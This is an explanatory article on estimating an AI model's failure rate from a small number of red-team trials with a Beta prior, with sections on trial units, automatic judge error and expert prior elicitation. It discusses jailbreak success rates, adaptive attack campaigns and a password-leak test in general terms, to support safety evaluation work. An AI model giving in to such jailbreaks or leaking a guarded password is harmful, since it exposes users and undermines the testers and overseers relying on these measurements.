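# Estimating a Model's Failure Rate from a Few Red-Team Trials with a Beta Prior, and When Expert Priors Mislead

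## The estimation problem and Raiffa and Schlaifer's method

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. When the system is an AI model, the testers try to make it do something dangerous, such as passing a stored password to a stranger, and count how often they succeed. Developers and regulators want to use that count to estimate the model's failure rate, which is the probability that one attempt of a stated kind makes the model show the dangerous behaviour. Each such attempt is called a red-team trial. The testers choose the kind of attempt in advance and score each trial as a failure if the model shows the behaviour, and as no failure otherwise.

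The Beta-Binomial method estimates the failure rate by combining the trial results with an expert's judgement from before the trials. The expert's judgement is expressed as a Beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, and the method updates it by adding the counts of failures and non-failures to those parameters. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, of Harvard Business School, built this kind of updating into a general system in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued 2000). Anyone can do the addition on paper, which is much of the method's appeal to a team with a few dozen results. But when trials are few, the expert's numbers can determine the estimate almost alone.

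### Why "no failures" is not a rate

A serious attempt to make a model fail can take a skilled tester hours, and someone must then read and judge the transcript. Thousands of trials may therefore be out of reach, and the behaviour may be rare. Suppose that 30 trials produce no failures. The obvious estimate, failures divided by trials, is zero, which is not credible. If the true failure rate is θ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1−θ)^30, which is 86% for a rate of 0.5%, 74% for 1% and 21% for 5%. This result is likely whether the model fails once in 200 attempts or once in 100, so it does little to help a laboratory tell those two rates apart.

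Larger tests have the same problem at lower failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security vendor's research lab, calculates this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of producing no harmful outputs across all 520 prompts. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, compared with 299 for a model with a true rate of 1%. Zero harmful outputs in 520 independent trials still support a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the rate, and Kaur wants laboratories to publish such bounds instead of reporting only that they saw no harm.

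The same calculation for 30 clean trials gives an upper bound of 9.5%, which is correct but too loose to act on for most dangerous behaviours. If the team cannot run more trials, the only other information is what people already know about the model, such as how its predecessor did, how its safeguards work, and what happened under milder attacks. The Beta-Binomial method expresses that knowledge in the same units as the trial counts.

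### From prior to posterior

The count comes first. If every trial has the same probability θ of ending in failure, independently of the others, then the probability of k failures in n trials is

$$P(k \mid \theta) = \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

This is the binomial formula. The factor $\theta^{k}$ covers the failures, $(1-\theta)^{n-k}$ covers the other trials, and the binomial coefficient is the number of orders in which the failures could have occurred (435 for two failures in 30 trials). The formula gives the probability of each possible count for a fixed θ. When the count is fixed and θ varies, statisticians call it the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed count is under each candidate rate. Two failures in 30 trials have a probability of 0.9% if the rate is 0.5%, and 26% if the rate is 5%. The likelihood is highest, at 28%, when the rate equals the observed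 fraction of failures, 6.7%.

A likelihood ranks the candidate rates, but it is not a probability distribution over them. To say "the rate is below 1% with probability 90%", we need a distribution to start from, called the prior. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every value of θ, then rescales the result so that the total probability is one. This gives the posterior, the distribution after the trials.

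For a rate, the convenient prior is the Beta distribution. Beta(a,b) has the density

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}, \qquad 0<\theta<1,$$

where B(a,b) is the constant that makes the area under the curve equal to one. The mean is a/(a+b). The sum a+b is the prior strength, the number of trials that the prior counts for, and it controls how tightly the curve gathers around the mean. Beta(1,1) is flat, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Beta(2,2) is a low mound centred on one half. Beta(0.5,0.5) is U-shaped and piles up near 0 and near 1. Beta(1,199) is highest at zero and falls away steeply, with 98% of its probability below a rate of 2%. Beta(5,995) has the same mean as Beta(1,199), 0.5%, but its prior strength is 1,000 instead of 200, and it forms a narrow hump just to the left of that mean.

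The Beta distribution has another use in AI testing that is easy to confuse with this one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a Beta distribution to the results of repeated attacks on many queries. There, a and b are estimated from the data and describe how the success rate varies between queries. In the method here, there is a single unknown rate, and a and b describe an expert's uncertainty about it before any data exist.

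The three-line derivation of the updating rule omits B(a,b) and the binomial coefficient because they do not contain θ, and the final rescaling restores the necessary constant. The sign ∝ means "proportional to".

$$\text{prior} \;\propto\; \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$$

$$\text{likelihood} \;\propto\; \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}$$

$$\text{posterior} \;\propto\; \theta^{a+k-1}(1-\theta)^{b+n-k-1}$$

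The last line is the formula of a Beta density with a+k in place of a and b+n−k in place of b. So a prior of Beta(a,b) and k failures in n trials give a posterior of Beta(a+k, b+n−k). Each failure adds one to the first parameter, and each clean trial adds one to the second. The team gets the same posterior whether it updates once after 30 trials or three times after ten each, because the totals are the same. A prior whose posterior stays in the same family is called a conjugate prior.

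### How the rule became a system

The Beta rule is older than the term "conjugate prior". *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?* (Fienberg, 2006) traces the problem of estimating an unknown binomial rate to Thomas Bayes and Pierre Simon Laplace, whose 1774 paper argued for a uniform prior, now written Beta(1,1). With this prior, k failures in n trials give a posterior mean of (k+1)/(n+2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. For 30 trials without a failure, the mean is 1/32, or 3.1%. Actuaries later wanted more flexible priors. *2 problems in the foundations of statistics* (Urquhart, 2005), a mailing-list post summarising a book by the statistician I. J. Good, reports that G. F. Hardy proposed Beta priors in 1889 and G. J. Lidstone did so again in 1920.

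By the 1950s such methods were out of favour. The dominant school, that of R. A. Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, did not use prior distributions for unknown rates. In *The Early Statistical Years*, a conversation published by Fienberg (2008), Raiffa recalls teaching this school's methods at Columbia University and gradually ceasing to believe in them. His typical problem was how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown. A manager already has opinions about demand and takes a sample to refine them.

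Raiffa moved to Harvard in 1957 and met Schlaifer, a classical historian who had taken over the Business School's statistics course because its only statistician had retired. Schlaifer read the standard works, decided that they did not address the businessman's main problem of deciding under uncertainty, and worked out a theory based on managers' own probability judgements. He had taken only one calculus course, so Raiffa taught him the mathematics he lacked. By Raiffa's account, when Schlaifer learned some linear algebra in the morning, he would find a use for it by the afternoon.

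Even statisticians who agreed with Raiffa and Schlaifer about the foundations doubted that anyone could apply them. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, lists two objections, that the approach was too complicated and that real experts would refuse to supply the judgements. Raiffa and Schlaifer answered the first with conjugate priors. Raiffa told Fienberg that a systematic treatment needed updating that "could be done algebraically", so for each common kind of data they had to find a family of priors that matched the form of the likelihood and also contained the posterior. They began writing in 1959 and published in 1961. To address the second objection, they and their students questioned design engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated, but the ranges they gave were too narrow.

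Fienberg told Raiffa that special cases of the approach went back at least to the nineteenth century, but that he had found no earlier source that set it out in full generality. The University of St Andrews' *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (C)* likewise traces the term and its supporting theory to the 1961 book, and adds that the British statistician George Barnard independently developed the same theory under the name "closed under sampling". The priority claim is better supported than the story of motives, which rests mostly on Raiffa's own recollections some forty years later.

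A count of failures in red-team trials is about the simplest kind of data in Raiffa and Schlaifer's book. The table of contents lists a general chapter on conjugate priors alongside one on "noninformative stopping" (when the reason for ending a test can be ignored), then covers the kinds of data one by one. The first is the Bernoulli process, a series of two-outcome trials with a constant probability, and normal and regression models come later.

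Ease of calculation matters less now than in 1961, because a computer can multiply any prior by any likelihood. An expert's opinion also doesn't have to follow a Beta distribution just because the algebra is convenient. The better reason to keep the Beta prior today is that readers can compare a+b with n to see how much of the answer came from the expert.

### What the rule takes for granted

The addition is valid only if the trials are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same results is equally probable. If two of 30 trials end in failure, for example, failures on trials 3 and 19 must be exactly as probable as failures on trials 29 and 30. This assumption is reasonable when testers draw their prompts at random from a fixed list, but wrong when they learn as they go, because failures then tend to cluster near the end. In that case, failures on the last two trials suggest that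 a tester has found an attack that works. The rule gives the same posterior wherever the failures occur, because it uses only k and n from the trials.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. While the rate is unknown, one result is evidence about the next. Under a Beta(1,199) prior, for example, a failure on the first trial raises the probability of a failure on the second from 0.5% to about 1%. The order of the results still doesn't affect their joint probability. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, introduced the concept in the 1930s as part of his case for treating probability as personal judgement. His theorem links it to the Beta-Binomial set-up. If a person regards a series of two-outcome trials as exchangeable, however long it continues, their probabilities are the same as if the trials were independent draws with one fixed but unknown rate and they held a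 prior over that rate. So an expert who judges the trials exchangeable has in effect accepted that there is a single rate θ to estimate, and without that judgement the expert has no single θ to put a prior on.

The rate must also be stationary, meaning that it stays the same during testing and from testing to use. It changes if a developer alters a filter after trial 15, or if users discover a new attack a month after release. Drift during the test also breaks exchangeability, and the order of the results may show it, for instance if all the failures come early. No calculation on the 30 results can detect a change after the test, so any argument that the rate in use will resemble the rate under test must rest on other evidence.

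An inspector testing light bulbs from a single batch can often assume both conditions hold, but red-teamers have less justification for doing so because their opponents adapt and the product changes.

### An invented case: Beta(1,199) and 30 trials

Before any trials, an expert who knows a model's earlier versions and its safeguards might expect a failure rate of 0.5% and be 95% sure that the rate is below 1.5%. Beta(1,199) fits both statements. Its mean is 1/200, or 0.5%. When a = 1, the probability that the rate is below x is 1−(1−x)^b, which is 95.1% for b = 199 and x = 1.5%.

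A red team then runs 30 trials of one agreed kind. In one possible result, the model never fails, as the expert would have predicted. In another, it fails twice, although the expert expected an average of 0.15 failures in 30 trials. In both cases, the addition gives the expert's judgement the weight of 200 trials and the red team's results the weight of 30.

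## Decide what counts as a trial and as a failure

Adding the expert's 200 trials to the red team's 30 makes sense only if the expert and the team mean the same thing by a trial. The expert might put the failure rate at 0.5% if a trial is one message from a stranger, but at 20% if it is an afternoon of attempts by a skilled tester, and both estimates could be right for the same model.

A failure rate describes a model combined with an attack procedure, a rule for sampling attacks and responses, and a judge (the person or program that decides whether a trial was a failure). Kaur points out that changing the procedure, the sampling or the scoring changes the rate even though the model stays the same.

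*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. It re-examines a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safety training. Against the same Llama 2 model, one jailbreak scored 89% and the other 31%. For the first, the experimenters drew 392 responses to each harmful prompt and scored the most harmful-looking one. For the second, they scored a single response. The two scores therefore measure different quantities. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also tried 160 harmful prompts on a smaller Llama 2 model with no jailbreak. Drawing 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting, they got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. An earlier study, with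 a slightly different judge, had reported 31% from one response per prompt.

The choice of prompts matters as well. Some of those 160 "harmful" prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts filed under political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where a compliant answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A team that uses such prompts will count acceptable answers as failures. (Whether even a good list resembles what attackers send after release is a separate problem.)

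### Prompt, response, run or campaign

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. The rate per response is the chance that a user gets a dangerous answer from one try. The rate per prompt is the share of prompts that produce at least one dangerous answer in a fixed number of tries, and it rises with that number. At 1% per response, the rate per prompt is 4.9% for five independent tries and 63% for a hundred.

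For a model that uses tools, the natural unit is a complete run, from a fresh start to a defined end. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, counts episodes that end in a yes-or-no outcome, and warns that the tokens, video frames and correlated actions inside an episode are not extra trials. In Singh's scheme, an episode that never reaches a scorable outcome, for instance because the agent crashes, uses up budget but supplies no observation. Scoring a crash as "no failure" would make the model look safer than the evidence supports. Dropping crashes is also risky, because if the attack causes them, the remaining runs no longer represent all attempts. Anthropic used whole sessions when it tested its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model for honesty in 2026. It simulated about 4,100 of them and had another AI model review them for eight kinds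 of misleading behaviour.

Campaigns are where teams are most likely to miscount. In a campaign, each attempt builds on the results of those before. An expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's reckoning. Suppose that probe 83 works. The failure rate is not one in 83, because the first 82 probes were steps towards the attack that worked, and the tester may now be able to repeat that attack at will. If all hundred probes fail, the tester may have spent them refining an idea that never had a chance, and the last refusal adds little to the one before it. (Prompts that reword one another cause a milder form of this problem.)

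The miscount greatly changes the result. The 95% upper credible bound is the value that the failure rate falls below with 95% posterior probability. With a uniform prior, this bound is 2.9% after a hundred clean trials and 78% after one.

A campaign that counts as only one trial can still be strong evidence. Kaur gives the invented example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards "acceptable". A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds ninefold towards a failure rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%. To get a second trial, the team has to restart the campaign with a different tester or random seed and no notes from the first. It also has to set a fixed length for each campaign, since a tester with a week will succeed more often than one with an hour.

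### The Claude 2 example

Anthropic's results for Claude 2, a 2023 model, are an example of reporting with an unclear unit. In its launch announcement, *Claude 2*, Anthropic described an automated test on harmful prompts, with regular manual checks, and called the model "2x better" than its predecessor at giving harmless responses. The model card gave counts, which Gizmodo reported as harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts. That is 1.2%, and Kaur calculated an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

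But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The four flagged cases are prompts, so dividing four by 1,640 would mix two units. If a prompt was flagged when any of its five responses was harmful, the number of harmful responses could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. If the flag instead depended on an average over the five, unflagged prompts could also have produced harmful responses, and there could be more than 20. Kaur notes that, for one flagged prompt, the card describes the jailbreak as disrupting about half of the sampled responses, but the total number of harmful responses is still unknown. The published numbers can update a prior about prompts, but users receive responses, and the failure rate per response can't be calculated from the card.

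### When the judge is wrong

Even with a clear unit, the team counts what the judge flags, which may differ from what the model did. A judge has two error rates. Its sensitivity s is the probability that it flags a real failure, and its false-positive rate f is the probability that it flags a trial in which no failure occurred. If the true failure rate is θ, the probability of a flag is

$$\theta s + (1-\theta) f.$$

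The first term covers real failures that the judge catches and the second covers false alarms.

A clean result is weaker evidence when the judge misses failures. With a uniform prior, no false positives and no flags in 30 trials, a perfect judge gives a Beta(1,31) posterior and an upper bound of 9.2%. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, a trial passes without a flag with probability 1−0.6θ instead of 1−θ, where θ is the failure rate. The posterior is then proportional to (1−0.6θ)^30, which is no longer a Beta distribution but is easy to integrate. The upper bound rises to 15.4%, which is the first bound divided by 0.6. If the judge catches only one failure in five, the bound is 46%.

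A strong prior hides this problem. Under Beta(1,199), lowering the judge's sensitivity from 100% to 60% raises the upper bound only from 1.30% to 1.37%, because the expert's prior counts as 200 trials that the judge never scored.

False alarms distort the estimated failure rate most when real failures are rare. The table shows what different judges would flag if the true failure rate were 0.5%.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Trials flagged | Flags that are real failures |
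|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 0% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 100% | 1% | 1.5% | 33% |
| 60% | 1% | 1.3% | 23% |
| 98.4% | 13.7% | 14.1% | 3.5% |

If the true failure rate is 0.5%, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate triples the apparent rate, and two in three of its flags are wrong. Even if the model never failed, this judge would have a 26% chance of flagging at least one of 30 trials. A single false flag would double the posterior mean under a Beta(1,199) prior, from 0.43% to 0.87%. False flags are more likely when each trial consists of many responses. With a 1% false-positive rate per response, the judge would flag at least one of 392 harmless responses 98% of the time.

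The last row of the table comes from a real judge. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compares a language-model judge with human readers on 500 responses. The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. It agreed with people 91% of the time, but that rate would be lower if unsafe responses had made up less than their actual share of more than a third. In all 43 false alarms, the model being tested had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly.

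### How good are automatic judges?

In the most worrying audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human readers checked 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Many of the flagged responses came from attacks that try a prompt up to 10,000 times, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection from the same responses, did only slightly better than chance on average. That selection leaves out every response the first judge had passed, including plain refusals that any judge should get right, so the result probably understates how well the judges would do on a full set of transcripts. The audit also can't measure how many failures the first judge missed, because nobody read the responses it had passed.

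In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the output's style could raise a safety judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit violence better than harmful advice in regulated fields such as finance. A sensitivity measured on one kind of failure may therefore be wrong for another.

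The judge's overall accuracy isn't enough either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second, the expected measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

A scoring process can miss failures even when the judge notices them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate again failed none. The developers had set the gate to respond to crashes and a few hard rules, but had never connected it to the judge's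 scores. The judge also assessed one turn at a time, while many defects were visible only across turns, such as a confirmation that referred to a proposal three turns earlier. The study covers one product, and the count of 23 relies on a single analyst, but the missing connection is visible in the logs without any human labels. A red team can guard against this problem by planting known failures and checking that the whole scoring process records them as failures. Kaur recommends a similar check on the attack, by running it against a model known to have the dangerous capability, because a clean result means little if the attack would have failed anyway.

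### Correcting the count

If s and f are known, the formula for the flag probability can be solved for the failure rate. With r for the share of trials flagged,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges and compares it with estimators that make fuller use of the human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add an interval that accounts for the error in estimating s and f from human-labelled examples.

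The correction works poorly when failures are rare and there are only a few dozen trials. If the judge flags nothing, the estimate is negative for any false-positive rate above zero. If the false-positive rate is zero, the estimate is zero however many failures the judge misses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when nothing is flagged, the true rate can't be estimated without independent human data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close together, and that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues give good reason to doubt that assumption. The labelled examples should also be sampled the same way as the trials. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error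 rates from a convenience sample can make the correction itself wrong.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use human labels to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit, and they require stronger evidence when they have few labels. Their main simulation uses a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged responses. They warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) covers the case where a team knows only bounds on the judge's error rates.

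A Bayesian team can put the flag probability directly into the likelihood, which keeps θ between 0 and 1, and can treat s as another unknown rate. If the judge catches 12 of 20 planted failures, a uniform prior on s gives a Beta(13,9) posterior. Averaging over that posterior raises the upper bound in the example from 15.4% to about 17%. The calculation needs a computer, and its accuracy depends on how closely the planted failures resemble real ones.

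For 30 trials, it is simpler for people to read everything. Lee and colleagues work out when a calibrated judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same human labels to measure the failure rate directly. By their formula, at a true rate of 0.5%, a judge that is equally accurate on failures and harmless trials would have to be right more than 99.5% of the time on each, even with unlimited responses to judge. People also make mistakes. When two annotators independently read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one flagged 15 and the other 9, and seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. Checking only the flagged trials removes most false alarms but finds no missed failures, so both readers need to see every transcript.

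### What to write down before the first trial

The team should settle all of this before it sees any results, since a definition chosen afterwards can turn a near miss into a failure or the reverse. For a model that holds a password it must not reveal to strangers, the record might contain these entries:

- The model version, its instructions, tools and filters, and its randomness setting.
- One trial is one fresh session of at most 20 messages. The tester draws a scripted attack at random from a fixed list, follows the script and carries nothing over from earlier sessions. The model answers each message once.
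- A failure occurs if the password, or enough of it to reconstruct the rest, appears in anything the stranger could read. Admitting that a password exists is not a failure.
- If a session crashes before the attack reaches the model, the tester replaces it and logs the crash. If it crashes later, the readers score whatever the stranger had received by then.
- Two people read every transcript separately, and a third settles disagreements. Beforehand, both score a mixed batch of clean transcripts and planted failures, which gives a rough s and f.
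- The team will run 30 trials. The expert reads all the entries above before giving a prior, so that the 0.5% refers to a session of this kind.

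## Turn an expert's judgement into a Beta prior

Few experts could name a and b directly. Statisticians instead ask about things an expert can picture, such as the number of failures in the next 200 sessions, and calculate a and b from the answers. They call this questioning elicitation. Two suitable answers are usually enough to determine a Beta distribution, but the choice of questions affects the result more than one might expect.

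### A mean and a percentile

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, report that people find it relatively easy to state a mean together with a high or low percentile. For the model that guards a password, the procedure would go like this:

1. Ask for the probability that the next trial will end in failure. The answer is the prior mean, m.
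2. Ask for a rate that the expert is 95% sure the true rate is below.
3. Set a = mN and b = (1−m)N, where N is the prior strength. Try values of N until the Beta distribution has 95% of its probability below the rate from step 2.

You can search for N in a spreadsheet. For the running example's answers, 0.5% and 1.5%, the Excel formula BETA.DIST(0.015, 1, 199, TRUE) gives 95%, so N = 200 fits.

Unfortunately, N = 4.4, which gives Beta(0.022, 4.378), fits as well. As N falls from 200, the probability of a failure rate below 1.5% dips to about 90% and then climbs back to 95%, because a weak prior with this mean puts almost all its probability near zero. Two failures in 30 trials would raise the mean to 1.3% under Beta(1,199) and to 5.9% under Beta(0.022, 4.378), although both priors match everything the expert said. The expert's median settles which one to use. Beta(1,199) has a median of 0.35%,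 while the other prior has a median of about three in a thousand trillion, and nobody would say the failure rate is as likely to be below that as above it.

The same ambiguity affects an example from Winkler and colleagues. An old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first report on a new agent covers 167 patients with no reactions. For the new agent's prior, Winkler and colleagues take the old risk, 0.15%, as the mean and suppose 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.75%, five times as high. They fit Beta(0.042, 27.96), which counts as 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the 167 patients, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% upper credible bound is 0.11%.

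But Beta(0.224, 149) also has a mean of 0.15% and 95% of its probability below 0.75%. With this prior, the same 167 patients give a posterior mean of 0.07% and an upper bound of 0.35%, both about three times as high as with the published fit. The published fit puts half of its probability on risks below about 1.4 in a billion, which is a strange belief about a close relative of a drug that harms 15 patients in 10,000. The alternative has a median of about one in 5,000 and seems closer to what a radiologist would mean. Both priors give an upper bound far below the 1.8% from the 167 patients alone. When Winkler and colleagues kept the prior mean at 0.15% and varied the prior strength from 1 to 5,000, the upper bound changed substantially but never exceeded 0.4%.

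### Two or three percentiles

Asking only for percentiles avoids the double solution, since no two Beta distributions share both a median and a 95th percentile. Hahn's *Re-examining informative prior elicitation through the lens of MCMC* credits Staël von Holstein (1971) with an early method that uses the median and the two quartiles. The expert names a rate that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, then splits each half the same way. An expert whose beliefs matched Beta(1,199) would give a median of 0.35% and quartiles of 0.14% and 0.69%.

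Three answers rarely fit a two-parameter curve exactly, so software finds the a and b that fit best. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, lists this "bisection" method alongside three others, in which experts divide the range into thirds, give probabilities for ranges the interviewer chooses, or place chips in bins to build a rough histogram. Free software can do the fitting, including an R package that Penn (2026) documents in *Prior Elicitation Methods*.

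The interviewer has to be clear about whether a number is a mean or a median, because the two differ in a skewed distribution. If the expert in the running example had meant 0.5% as a median, the fit would be roughly Beta(1.77, 288), with a mean of 0.61% and a prior strength of 290.

A close fit doesn't show that the expert's beliefs follow a Beta distribution. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007), in *Uncertainty in Prior Elicitations*, note that a few percentiles never identify one distribution, and that analysts usually pick a convenient family. According to Hahn, some of Staël von Holstein's subjects seemed to be trying to describe distributions outside the Beta family. They may have made mistakes, or their beliefs may have had another shape. Hahn also criticises software that forces each answer to agree with earlier ones, because a mistake in the first answer then distorts the rest.

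An analyst can check the prior by showing the expert a prediction it implies that the expert wasn't asked about. For example, Beta(1,199) implies a 13% chance of at least one failure in 30 trials. An expert who thinks the chance is closer to 50% should revise the answers used to set the prior.

### Past trials as a prior

Sometimes the expert's opinion rests on a record of earlier tests. If the expert considers that record equivalent to N trials and expects a failure rate of m, the prior is Beta(mN, (1−m)N). For example, a record equivalent to 200 trials with one failure gives Beta(1, 199).

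This arithmetic treats the earlier trials as the expert's only information. If the team instead starts from the flat prior, Beta(1,1), and adds one failure in 200 trials, it gets Beta(2,200), which has a mean of 1%. With so few failures, the choice of starting prior doubles the estimate. (The next section compares the usual starting priors.)

When the model has changed, each old trial should also count as less than one new trial. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, make this point about clinical trials that borrow data from earlier studies. Because studies differ, the borrowed data are worth fewer patients than the earlier studies enrolled. A red team with two failures in 400 sessions on last year's model might count each session as half a trial, which also gives Beta(1,199). The expert should have to justify the choice of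 one half, since it is also a judgement.

### Questions about results

People who struggle to give percentiles for an unknown rate may find counts easier. Chaloner and Duncan (1983), in *Assessment of a Beta Prior Distribution*, describe an interactive program that uses counts. The expert imagines a set of trials, gives the most likely number of failures, and judges how likely other numbers are by comparison. The program calculates a and b from the answers and prompts the expert to reconsider any that conflict.

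An expert who held a Beta(1,199) prior would name zero as the most probable number of failures in 200 future sessions. One failure would be half as probable as none, and two failures would be a quarter as probable as none. These probabilities are predictive, meaning they average over the expert's uncertainty about the failure rate. Chaloner and Duncan's method is therefore known as predictive modal estimation, or PM, though some later authors expand the initials as "posterior mode".

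Another approach uses what I. J. Good called imaginary results. The interviewer first asks for the prior mean m, then asks what the expert would believe after seeing some invented data, for instance two failures in 50 trials. Under a Beta prior of strength N, the mean after k failures in n trials is (mN+k)/(N+n). Setting this equal to the expert's answer, m₁, and solving for N gives

$$N = \frac{k - m_1 n}{m_1 - m}.$$

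An expert who starts at 0.5% and would move to 1.2% after two failures in 50 trials has a prior strength of (2 − 0.6)/0.007 = 200, which gives Beta(1,199) again. The strength would be about 67 if the expert moved to 2%, and 20 if the expert moved to 3%. At 4%, the observed fraction, the strength is zero and the expert's estimate depends only on the data.

Asking the expert about a second invented result tests whether a Beta distribution fits their belief. With a strength of 200, no failures in 50 trials should lower the expert's mean from 0.5% to 0.4%. Suppose the expert agrees with 0.4% but would raise the mean to 3% after two failures in 50 trials. The first answer implies a strength of 200 and the second a strength of 20, so no single Beta prior fits both. The expert may think that the safeguards either work well or hardly work at all, which a mixture of two priors, covered later, can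 express.

*A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* (Gavasakar, 1988) compared the PM method with a new one based on imaginary results. The comparison used a simulation with an explicit model of the errors experts make in their answers, and the PM method appeared more sensitive to those errors.

The running example shows how this can happen. In the PM questions, suppose the expert says two failures are 20% or 30% as likely as none, instead of 25%, and answers the rest correctly. The fitted strength becomes 463 or 87 instead of 200. An error of the same relative size in the imaginary-results answer, from 1.2% to 0.96% or 1.44%, gives 330 or 136, which is still a wide range. *Elicitation of a beta prior for bayesian inference in clinical trials* (2008) observes that medical investigators can seldom state such quantities precisely, and also uses simulation to study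 the effect on the prior. Simulations like these show how much an error changes the prior, but not which questions people answer best. A method that tolerates errors could still do worse if its questions confuse people more.

### Show the expert the prior strength

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the expert's mean and the observed fraction of failures:

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n} = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{n}{N+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}, \qquad N = a+b.$$

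With N = 200 and n = 30, the expert's weight is 87% and the red team's is 13%. The expert didn't choose those weights directly. They follow from the expert's statement that the rate was probably below 1.5%, which implies as much knowledge as 200 trials would provide, even though it sounds cautious. An expert whose opinion comes from watching 40 sessions should see the number 200 and have a chance to widen the range.

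Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, recommend this kind of feedback and suggest as a rule of thumb that, with ten observations, a prior strength of 1 is reasonable but a strength of 20 lets the prior dominate. Their main example is a trial of two cancer drugs in combination, planned for 60 patients. The doctors' answers about each drug on its own were equivalent to data from 547 and 757 patients. Morita and colleagues considered this appropriate because doctors had long experience with both drugs. If that experience had come from trials with about 100 patients each, they say, the doctors should have revised their answers after seeing these numbers.

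A strong prior does little harm when the data include far more trials than the prior counts as. Winkler and colleagues describe one author's newborn daughter, who was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. They consulted medical experts and chose Beta(1,999) as the prior for the test's false-positive rate. This prior counts as 1,000 trials, only about 7% of the combined total.

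The same case shows why experts shouldn't adjust their estimates to be cautious. When the posterior mean was used as the false-positive rate, the baby had a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. Using a "conservative" upper bound instead lowered that chance to 1.8%, because a positive result is weaker evidence when false positives are more common. A red team that overstates its judge's false-positive rate will dismiss real failures for the same reason.

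Teams that report a prior strength should say that they mean a+b, because other definitions exist. Neuenschwander and colleagues propose one based on the curvature of the prior, which has advantages for more complicated models. When applied directly to the failure rate, their definition gives a strength of 1 for Beta(1,199) and every other Beta(1,b) with b above 1, which they call somewhat surprising. It is undefined for the contrast-agent prior, where a is below 1. When applied to the log-odds of the rate, it always gives a+b.

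### When several experts disagree

A team that wants more than one opinion can use an established protocol such as Delphi or SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. In SHELF, the experts meet. They first make private judgements, then discuss the curves fitted to those judgements with a facilitator and agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to them all.

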